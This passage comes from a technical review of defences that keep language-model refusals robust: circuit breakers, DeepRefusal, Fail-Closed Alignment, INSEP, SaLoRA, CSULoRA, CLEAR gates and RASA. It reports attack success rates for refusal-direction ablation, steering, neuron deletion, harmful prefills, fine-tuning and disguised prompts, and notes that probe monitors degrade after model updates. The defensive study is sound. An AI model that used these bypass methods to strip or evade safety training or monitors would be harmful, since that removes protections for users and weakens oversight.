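L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_break + α(t/2T)·L_keep.

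For Llama-3-8B, α was 10, so over the 150 training steps the weight on disrupting harmful states fell from about 10 to 5, while the weight on protecting the rest of the model rose from about 0 to 5. The researchers measured L_break at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

A model that refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that this training is meant to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues included harmful replies in the training data without the requests that led to them. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

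The original weights stay frozen and no steering vector is present during training, so this isn't co-training in the strict sense. The study did test the finished models against steering. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and two measures of side effects. MT-Bench scores conversational ability out of 10.

| | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
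|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Steered with a vector | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler option that leaves the model frozen. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on the same data and stopped the reply whenever the probe detected harmful content. They set its threshold so that it blocked about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. Over five tests on Llama-3-8B, the better of two probes cut harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit breakers cut them to 3.1%. On Mistral-7B, the probe cut them from 80.6% to 14.3%, and circuit breakers to 11.2%. The probe therefore provided most of the benefit of circuit breakers. However, the adversaries in these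 tests weren't trying to fool the probe, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the probe out.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

Later results were much more mixed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ablated the refusal direction in models with circuit breakers, using a direction computed from either the original model or the defended one. The defended Llama-3-8B answered 48.0% of harmful requests when the original model's direction was ablated, but only 1.2% when its own was. Llama-2-7B showed the opposite pattern, answering 7.9% with the original model's direction ablated and 66.0% with its own. Gemma-7B answered 27.8% and 39.5%, respectively. An attacker who tried both directions would therefore have obtained answers to at least 39.5% of harmful requests on each model.

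The broadest comparison so far comes from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. They applied seven defences to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tested each against five attacks. A model that writes gibberish gives no harmful answers, so they combined safety and usefulness in one score:

score = (1 − harm) × (worst of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU score kept).

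Over-refusal is the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. A model that gave no harmful answers but was incoherent half the time could score at most 0.5.

Circuit breakers scored an average of 0.563 across the eight models, compared with 0.469 for no defence. They doubled the score on Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.376 to 0.766, but made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-7B (0.459 with them and 0.471 without). On Mistral-7B, they nearly eliminated harmful answers, but only 62% of the replies were coherent. These results used each method's default settings. After a search for better settings, circuit breakers scored 0.763 on Qwen2.5-7B, so their failure there was mostly due to the default settings.

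### Training with the refusal direction removed

Circuit breaker training leaves the refusal direction in place. DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, removes it at random while the model practises refusing. They compute the direction once, before training, and then change the activations at each layer and token position to

h′ = h − m(h·r)r,

where m is 1 or 0. For m to be 1, two random draws must both succeed, one for the layer and one for the token position, each with probability p. At p = 0.5, the ablation therefore applies about a quarter of the time. The loss is the usual error in predicting the text of a refusal, computed with these changed activations. Some training examples also begin with part of a harmful reply, so that the model learns to stop and refuse partway through.

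This resembles the toy example in which the model learned to ignore its handle, but here the developer wants that result, because refusal should stop depending on the direction.

After training with p = 0.5, Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of harmful requests when its own direction was ablated, compared with 92.5% for the original model. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 78.9% to zero, but Llama-2-7B still answered 36.9%, down from 90.4%. The best evidence that the ablation itself matters comes from Llama-3-8B models trained on the same data with different values of p. The last column uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

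| p | Harmful requests answered, original direction removed | Harmful requests answered, trained model's own direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model could mostly refuse without the old direction, but removing a newly computed one still disabled refusal. The model had apparently moved refusal to a new direction instead of spreading it out. A developer who tested only the old direction would have thought that the defence worked. At p = 0.5, removing either direction had little effect. (The 3.3% here and the 0.2% in the main results are for the same setting, so differences of a few points mean little.)

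More ablation also made this model refuse more harmless requests. But Llama-2-7B refused 21.5% of harmless requests after training with DeepRefusal, compared with 43.0% after training on the same data without ablation. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 8.5% and 36.0%. DeepRefusal mostly preserved general abilities. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score barely changed, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

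ReFAT, the method in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), recomputes the direction every four training steps to keep up with changes in the model. When Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction, it became unstable, and the trained model answered 75.8% of harmful requests once they removed its own direction. ReFAT also scored below undefended models on average in Brugere and colleagues' tests (0.391 against 0.469). The low score may partly reflect implementation problems, since Coalson and Hong say that ReFAT has no official code and that they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. A related method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), which simulates removing refusal during training, cut the removal's success rate from 93% to 49%.

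DeepRefusal also did worse when other researchers tested it. Coalson and Hong found that Llama-3-8B trained with DeepRefusal answered 16% of harmful requests after they removed a difference-in-means direction, and 37.5% after they removed a direction found by optimisation. Nobody has explained the gap between these figures and the 0.2% originally reported.

### Removing every direction found so far

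A model trained without one direction can move refusal to another, as Llama-3-8B seems to have done at p = 0.3. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by repeating the process and keeping all the earlier directions disabled. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed.

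If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors that span all the listed directions, the third step uses

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

which reduces to the earlier formula when the list has one entry. The loss has two parts:

L = −log p(refusal | harmful request, with h′) + λ·KL(original model ‖ new model) on harmless requests.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's predictions differ from the original's. The researchers left all the directions in place for harmless requests and set λ to 1. They ran ten rounds on each of five models, with 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, then kept the version that performed best on separate requests.

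The table gives averages over the five models, except for the second row, which covers four. The borderline requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

| | No defence | DeepRefusal | Fail-Closed Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, six prompt attacks | 28.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests answered, refusal direction removed | 75.4% | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Borderline requests answered | 92.4% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
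| Accuracy on six general tests | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| MT-Bench | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Fail-Closed Alignment did better than DeepRefusal on both safety and over-refusal, but the models still refused more borderline requests after training than before. The worst case was Llama-2-7B, which went from answering 72% of them to 46%.

Some methods that never remove the refusal direction during training also helped models keep refusing after it was removed. Models trained on refusals that interrupt a harmful reply answered about 12% of harmful requests, about the same as with DeepRefusal. Models trained against perturbed input vectors answered 5.5%, although each training step takes about 5.5 times as much compute as in Fail-Closed Alignment. These results are hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' comparison, in which Llama-3-8B answered 77.7% of harmful requests after training on interrupted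 replies without ablation. The methods also used different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ablation.

Coalson and Hong tested their main idea with a well-matched comparison. They trained a second version of Llama-3-8B, removing only the newest direction in each round and leaving the earlier ones available. With all ten directions removed, this version answered 97% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the model trained with the full method. Both models had several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the full method's model could refuse without them.

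The 1% figure applies only to directions found during training. When the researchers optimised a new direction for the finished Llama-3-8B, removing it made the model answer 17% of harmful requests. The model also answered more than 80% when its reply had already begun with a harmful opening, which this method doesn't train against. The last five of the ten directions were hardly active on any of the requests, so the results don't show that the model has ten separate ways of refusing.

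The redundancy seems to extend beyond directions. Coalson and Hong deleted neurons associated with refusal. In three of the four original models tested, this could raise the rate of harmful answers to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After Fail-Closed training, accuracy fell by about 19% before the rate of harmful answers first passed 85%.

### Does other safety training spread refusal out?

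Disturbing a model's activations during training doesn't necessarily produce redundancy. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the activations that make the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The changes can point in any direction, unlike those in DeepRefusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Llama-2-7B. The researchers expected refusal to spread out, but it became more concentrated. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, up from 54% in the original model.

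After Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the latently trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the training didn't help. A model trained with changes to its input vectors refused 38.1%. Removing the latently trained model's direction also reduced refusals most in all three models, so the training seems to have made refusal easier to locate.

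Developers can also build safety in during pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training data had received different safety treatments. They removed an estimated refusal direction from each version and tested the modified model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

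| Training data | Refusal of harmful requests after removal |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text | Fell sharply, from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful content | Changed little |
| The same rewritten data, plus example refusals instead of tags | Fell less |
| All of these | Changed least |

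Like CTRL's control codes, the tags label text during pretraining. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several treatments spreads safety across the network, while training only on refusals concentrates it. They didn't test the claim about refusals, because none of their six versions had refusals as its only treatment.

It is also unclear whether the study removed the right direction. According to its description of the method, it subtracted each group's average from that group's activations before looking for the direction with the most variation. This removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which the other studies use as the refusal direction. A version that kept refusing may therefore have kept its refusal direction. This could also explain why Qwen3 lost no refusals in the same study.

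### What the developer loses

Developers use the refusal direction too. They might subtract some of it from a model that refuses too many harmless requests, or add some to make a model more cautious. If training gives the model several redundant ways to refuse, these adjustments may stop working.

A simple example suggests that after this training, a single vector could still turn refusal on but could no longer turn it off. Suppose a network has three separate detectors for harmful requests and refuses if any of them scores above 3. A harmful request scores 5 on all three, so if one detector is set to zero, the other two still trigger a refusal. A harmless request scores 0 on all three, and adding 5 to one detector is enough to make the network refuse.

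Coalson and Hong's measurements are consistent with this. They gave three trained models harmless requests and added each of the ten directions to the models' activations. In each model, four to six of the directions cut the share of requests answered to below 80%, and two or three cut it to below 10%. Adding one direction could thus still cause refusals, even though removing all ten from Llama-3-8B had almost no effect on its refusal of harmful requests.

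This doesn't show that developers keep fine control. The researchers didn't compare the effect with that of adding a refusal vector to the original models, or test whether subtracting a direction reduces over-refusal. The claim that developers would find it hard to make these models more permissive with a vector is an inference.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) measured how training against a vector affects later steering, which the studies of preventative steering did not measure. The researchers wanted to strengthen traits that a model was learning from examples of better and worse answers. They used preventative steering in reverse, pushing the model away from the desired trait during training so that the weights had to learn more of it.

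After this training, the refusal vector computed beforehand and a new one computed afterwards both steered the model less well. If refusal had only moved to a new direction, the new vector should have worked as well as the old one originally did. Either the model now responds less to the direction, or a single direction captures less of its refusal behaviour. The other training methods that Bhalla and colleagues tested left steering intact, so further training doesn't always weaken it.

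This is direct evidence that training against a vector can make a model harder to steer later. But the method subtracts a vector instead of ablating the direction, and it doesn't build redundancy in rounds. Applying the result to DeepRefusal or Fail-Closed Alignment is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

Brugere and colleagues' own defence, INSEP, might have a similar cost for a different reason. It trains an adapter to make activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, so that an adversary can't estimate the direction well. The adapter lowers the ratio

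d = (difference between the two averages along r)² / (sum of the two variances along r),

while other parts of the loss preserve the model's normal answers and refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after removing the direction fell from 0.801 to 0.052, while over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%. INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. However, its training included practice at refusing after a harmful opening, which was one of the five attacks and which the other defences didn't train for. The researchers also didn't test adversaries who optimise a new direction on the defended model or who fine-tune it.

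The ratio d is close to the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict how well a vector steers. If a low ratio also means poor steering after INSEP training, a developer's difference-in-means vector for refusal should work badly. A simple probe that measures harmfulness along that direction would also have less signal to detect. Brugere and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

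A developer could perhaps avoid some of this drawback by keeping two versions of the model. Circuit breakers, DeepRefusal and INSEP all use low-rank adapters, and Fail-Closed Alignment works about as well with one. The developer could merge the adapter into the weights before publishing them and keep an easily steered copy without it for internal use. This only helps if the original weights stay private. The models in these experiments were already public, so an adversary could start from the original.

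## Do safety adapters, gates and routers keep working when the model is trained further?

When a developer or customer trains a released model further, a control interface built for the earlier version can stop working in two ways. Training may move the representation that the interface acts on, or the interface may still act as designed while the weights around it learn to produce the old behaviour in a way that bypasses it. The decisive test is to train the model further and then try the interface again, but most studies of safety adapters, gates and routers skip this step.

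### When the representation moves

Suppose a developer computes a model's direction v for some concept, and fine-tuning then rotates the model's direction for that concept by 60 degrees. Because cos 60° is 0.5, a push along v now moves the activation only half as far along the new direction, and also moves it perpendicular to that direction. A detector that measures the concept along v also picks up only half of the signal.

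Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often detectors fail in this way. The detectors were linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan froze the probes, updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the probes again at six layers. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

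| Update | Probes losing at least 0.05 AUC | Probes falling below 0.70 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), three kinds | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Merging the adapter into the weights made no difference, so the damage came from what the adapter had learned. Over all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes.

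New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so in most cases the information was still in the model and fine-tuning had mainly moved it. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled examples by realigning the activations, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe only reads activations, though, and Billa's results in the second section showed that a direction can be good for reading and useless for steering. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested steering itself. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer of a frozen model, with the aim of improving its mathematics, and then moved the vectors to other versions of the same model. They report a normalised gain:

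gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none).

If a model solves 30% of problems with no vectors, 50% with its own vectors and 40% with borrowed ones, the gain is 0.5. A negative value means the model solves fewer problems with borrowed vectors than with none.

| Model family | Base vectors on the instruct version | Base vectors on the mathematics version | Instruct vectors on the base version |
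|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | – | 0.28 |

The first two columns of numbers are the closest to a developer's situation, because the base model comes first and the other versions were made by training it further. Vectors kept at least half of their gain through instruction tuning but only about a third through specialised mathematics training. Nine of the 14 transfers had gains between 0.3 and 0.75, and the full range was −0.34 to 0.94. The negative result came from putting the mathematics version's vectors into the 7B instruct model.

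These vectors may also transfer more easily than safety vectors would. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer gave over half the benefit of full training, mostly by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of that improvement. An effect this simple could persist through almost any change inside the network, whereas a vector for honesty has to match something much more specific there.

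### When the behaviour returns by another route

An interface can also lose its effect without going stale. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. One edit made replies shorter. The other suppressed refusal, which is the opposite of what a safety developer wants but is easy to measure. They fine-tuned the models either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a separate model scores highly.

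| Average over five models | Original | With the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief reply, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To compare models, Glass and colleagues calculate how much of the steering effect remains:

preservation = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − edited).

For Llama-3.1-8B, the edit cut the refusal rate from 96% to 1%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it back to 51%. Preservation, the share of the edit's effect that remained, was therefore (96 − 51)/(96 − 1), or 0.47. Average preservation for the refusal edit was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data, so the gap doesn't show that RLHF preserves edits better in general.

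The refusals came back even though the edit was still in place. Glass and colleagues found that at most 0.79% of the weights' original component along the steering direction had returned in any run. The rest of the network had apparently learned to refuse without that component. This resembles the toy example in the first section, where the other weights learn to compensate for a handle that is always on. A developer therefore can't confirm that an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights.

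Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, so very little opposing data may be enough to weaken an edit, at least when the model already knows the behaviour that the edit suppresses. Glass and colleagues argue that how much of its effect an edit loses depends on how strongly the training opposes it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same supervised data left the brevity edit fully effective in three Llama models but eliminated its effect in SOLAR-10.7B.

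Here the behaviour that came back was refusal, which most developers would welcome. But if a developer had edited a model to suppress flattery, a customer's data might contain enough flattering answers to bring it back in the same way.

### Keeping refusal through fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training, with no added interface, also weakens under fine-tuning. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0% to 23.7% with a rank-16 adapter and to 31.7% with a rank-32 adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes how an adapter trained only on a specialist subject can remove refusals from the combined model.

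Li and colleagues looked for the cause with probes that separated harmful from harmless conversations. After the LoRA training, the accuracy of the original model's probes fell by more than 10% at each layer. They concluded that the adapter had changed the features that normally trigger a refusal, so the refusal mechanism remained but no longer received its usual input.

Their method, SaLoRA, tries to keep the adapter away from those features. They run a few hundred harmful requests with safe replies through the model and find the 32 directions that best capture each layer's output on them. If these are the columns of U, the layer computes

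output = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x, where C = I − UUᵀ.

W is the original weight matrix, and A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting values, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. The fixed matrix C removes any change the adapter makes to the output along the protected directions. For example, if the first coordinate were protected, C would reduce a change of (3, 4) to (0, 4). But this protects each layer only from its own adapter. Earlier adapters still change the input x, so Wx can change along the protected directions.

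After training on Alpaca with SaLoRA, Llama-2-7B answered 3.5% of harmful requests at rank 16 and 4.4% at rank 32. It didn't seem to learn less, since it averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense tests at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for LoRA. But SaLoRA also sets the adapter's starting values to suit the task, and without them it scored below LoRA, so the projection by itself makes learning harder. The safety test favoured SaLoRA somewhat because the harmful requests came from the same collection as those used to find U.

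CSULoRA lets ordinary LoRA training finish and then corrects the adapter. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the difference between a safety-trained model and the base model it came from:

V = W_aligned − W_base.

They take the main output directions of V as the columns of U_L and its main input directions as the columns of U_R, which gives two projections:

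P_L = U_L U_Lᵀ and P_R = U_R U_Rᵀ.

The adapter's update ΔW = BA then splits into four blocks, according to whether its outputs and inputs lie inside these subspaces. CSULoRA keeps the block P_L ΔW P_R, which is inside both, and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1/(1 + E/E_ref),

where E is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and E_ref is the energy of the kept block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the kept block has energy 20 and the others have 60, 10 and 10. Then E_ref is 25, so the large block shrinks to 29% of its size and the small ones to 71%. Finally, CSULoRA rounds the result back to the adapter's original rank.

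The two methods use their subspaces in opposite ways. SaLoRA keeps the update out of directions associated with safe replies, while CSULoRA favours the part of the update in directions that earlier alignment training changed. Good results from either therefore don't show where safety is located in the network. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace only a proxy.

They compared both methods in a harsher setting, with 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table also includes SafeLoRA, an earlier method that projects selected layers of the adapter onto a subspace computed from V. Utility is the average score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

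| | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3.2-3B: utility | Gemma-3-4B: harmful requests answered | Gemma-3-4B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

SaLoRA helped on only one of the two models. CSULoRA restored safety on both, but on Llama it lost about 40% of LoRA's utility gain. Correcting the adapter after training therefore worked much better here than constraining it for safety during training. However, CSULoRA used the full weights of two models, while SaLoRA had only 64 safety examples, far fewer than in Li and colleagues' own tests. The comparison also lacks a simple control that scales down the whole adapter by a fixed amount. Finally, the evaluation counted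 a request as answered if the response didn't match a text pattern for refusals, so the figures don't measure how harmful the answers were.

Neither study tested whether its protection survives a further round of training. Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA only after the round in which C was present. They then merge C into the saved adapter, so C would no longer constrain the training if a customer trained the model again with ordinary LoRA. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did no further training after their correction. The correction wouldn't need to last if a company that offers fine-tuning as a service repeated it after every round, but a company that publishes its weights can't repeat it when others train the model.

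*SafeGene* (2026) similarly reuses one safety adapter across models of the same family. It attaches the adapter after each model has learned its own task, then uses a few examples to readjust a single number for each selected layer. Accuracy on the tasks stays nearly unchanged. This tests an existing adapter on models that have had further training, but it doesn't show that the adapter would work without readjustment.

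### A gate that sets the adapter's strength

A safety adapter that is always on can make a model worse at harmless tasks. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a gate, a small network that reads the model's activations on the prompt at three layers and outputs a score g between 0 and 1. In each layer with an adapter, the model then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h,

where ΔW is the adapter's update. At g = 0 the model is exactly the original, at g = 0.1 it gets a tenth of the adapter's change, and at g = 1 it gets all of it. The gate runs once, before the reply starts, and the score stays fixed until the reply ends.

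The gate and the adapter train together while the original weights stay frozen. About 260,000 labelled prompts teach the gate to give unsafe prompts high scores and safe ones low scores. To separate them further, an extra loss compares an unsafe prompt u with a safe prompt s:

L_pair = max(0, m − (g_u − g_s)).

It is zero once the unsafe prompt's score is higher by at least m. The adapter learns safe replies from the unsafe prompts only.

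| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The gate preserved most of the model's math ability, but MMLU fell as much with the gate as without it. A gate score of zero would leave the model unchanged, so the gate must have partly switched on the adapter for some of MMLU's ordinary exam questions. A Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers still answered 15.5% of the same harmful requests. On Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR refused 9.6% of harmless requests, more than twice as many as with the adapter always on.

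If the gate scores a harmless prompt too high, the user may get a needless refusal. When an unsafe prompt scores too low, the adapter is almost off and the model responds much as it did before this training. The gate separated safe from unsafe prompts better in larger models, with an AUC of 0.78 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.96 on the 7B version. CLEAR still cut harmful answers on the 0.5B model from 22.5% to 0.25%, even though unsafe prompts scored on average only 0.09 higher than safe ones. The adapter was probably on to a similar degree for both, so the gate probably contributed little to that result.

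*CLEAR* doesn't test its gate or adapter after further training of the underlying model, and nobody has tested GRAM's modules after instruction tuning. Further training could make either part of CLEAR less reliable. The gate is a kind of probe, and Duan found that 36% of probes for harmful requests lost at least 0.05 AUC across all the updates, even though these included quantisations that did almost no harm. If fine-tuning lowered the gate's scores on unsafe prompts, the safety adapter would switch off when it was needed, and tests on harmless prompts wouldn't reveal the problem. An adapter that is always on can't fail in this way, although it may suit the new weights less well. Duan's realignment might also repair the gate, but this needs testing.

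### When the router avoids an expert instead of repairing it

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which parts of the network, called experts, handle a prompt. Safety training can change the router, the experts or both. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that training everything at once permits a shortcut. If a harmful prompt reaches an expert that helps with it, training can teach that expert to refuse or teach the router to send the prompt elsewhere. Either change lowers the loss, but rerouting leaves the unsafe expert unchanged, and a differently worded prompt may still reach it.

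A simplified example shows why the shortcut can win. Let the router give a weight p to an unsafe expert that refuses with strength r, and give the rest to a safe expert that always refuses. Then

refusal = p·r + (1 − p).

Increasing r by a small amount raises refusal by p times that amount, while decreasing p by the same amount raises it by (1 − r) times that amount. If p starts at 0.5 and r at 0, the training signal is twice as strong on the unsafe expert as on the router. If p drops to 0.1 while r is still 0, it is ten times as strong. As the router learns to avoid the expert, training repairs the expert less.

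The method that Liang and colleagues propose, RASA, separates the two steps. It uses pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plainly worded, which the model refuses, and one disguised, which it answers. The experts that are active more often on the disguised versions count as safety-critical, and RASA selects about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. It freezes the router and trains only these experts to refuse. Then it freezes all the experts and trains the router to treat disguised prompts like plain ones, by minimising

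L_router = average over layers of KL(routing on plain prompts ‖ routing on disguised prompts).

It repeats both steps for three rounds.

To check for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, then forced it to use its original routing while it read the prompt. When the model had been trained by ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, this cut the share of harmless replies to three kinds of disguised request from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%. When it had been trained with RASA, the share fell from 100% to between 94% and 96%. But this was an easier test for RASA, because its training had changed the routing much less and restoring the original routing therefore disturbed the model less.

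Two other experiments avoid that problem and show that the repair was in the safety-critical experts. Returning only those experts to their original weights cut the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while returning the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. An adversary who knew about the method and could optimise inputs using the model's weights succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning.

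These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating the experts and the router in turn, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes far more of the model. A closer comparison is with updating both at the same time. This reduced the share of harmless replies by up to 8 percentage points on the kind of disguise used in training, and raised refusals of harmless requests by 2 to 11 points. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B it often protected better against other kinds of disguise. Updating both at once therefore seems somewhat worse overall, but by much less than the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning suggests.

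Liang and colleagues didn't train their models further after RASA, but their restored-routing test imitates one possible effect of further training, which is to move the routing back. On that evidence, a model whose refusals depend on its router could lose much of its safety when a customer fine-tunes it, while one with repaired experts should be less exposed. But fine-tuning would also change the experts' weights, which the test left alone. SafeMoE, which Liang and colleagues use as a baseline, addresses the routing problem by keeping the routing close to a safe model's during fine-tuning. In their tests it gave little protection against disguised requests, which it wasn't designed to handle. Nobody seems to have combined RASA with SafeMoE and then fine-tuned the result.
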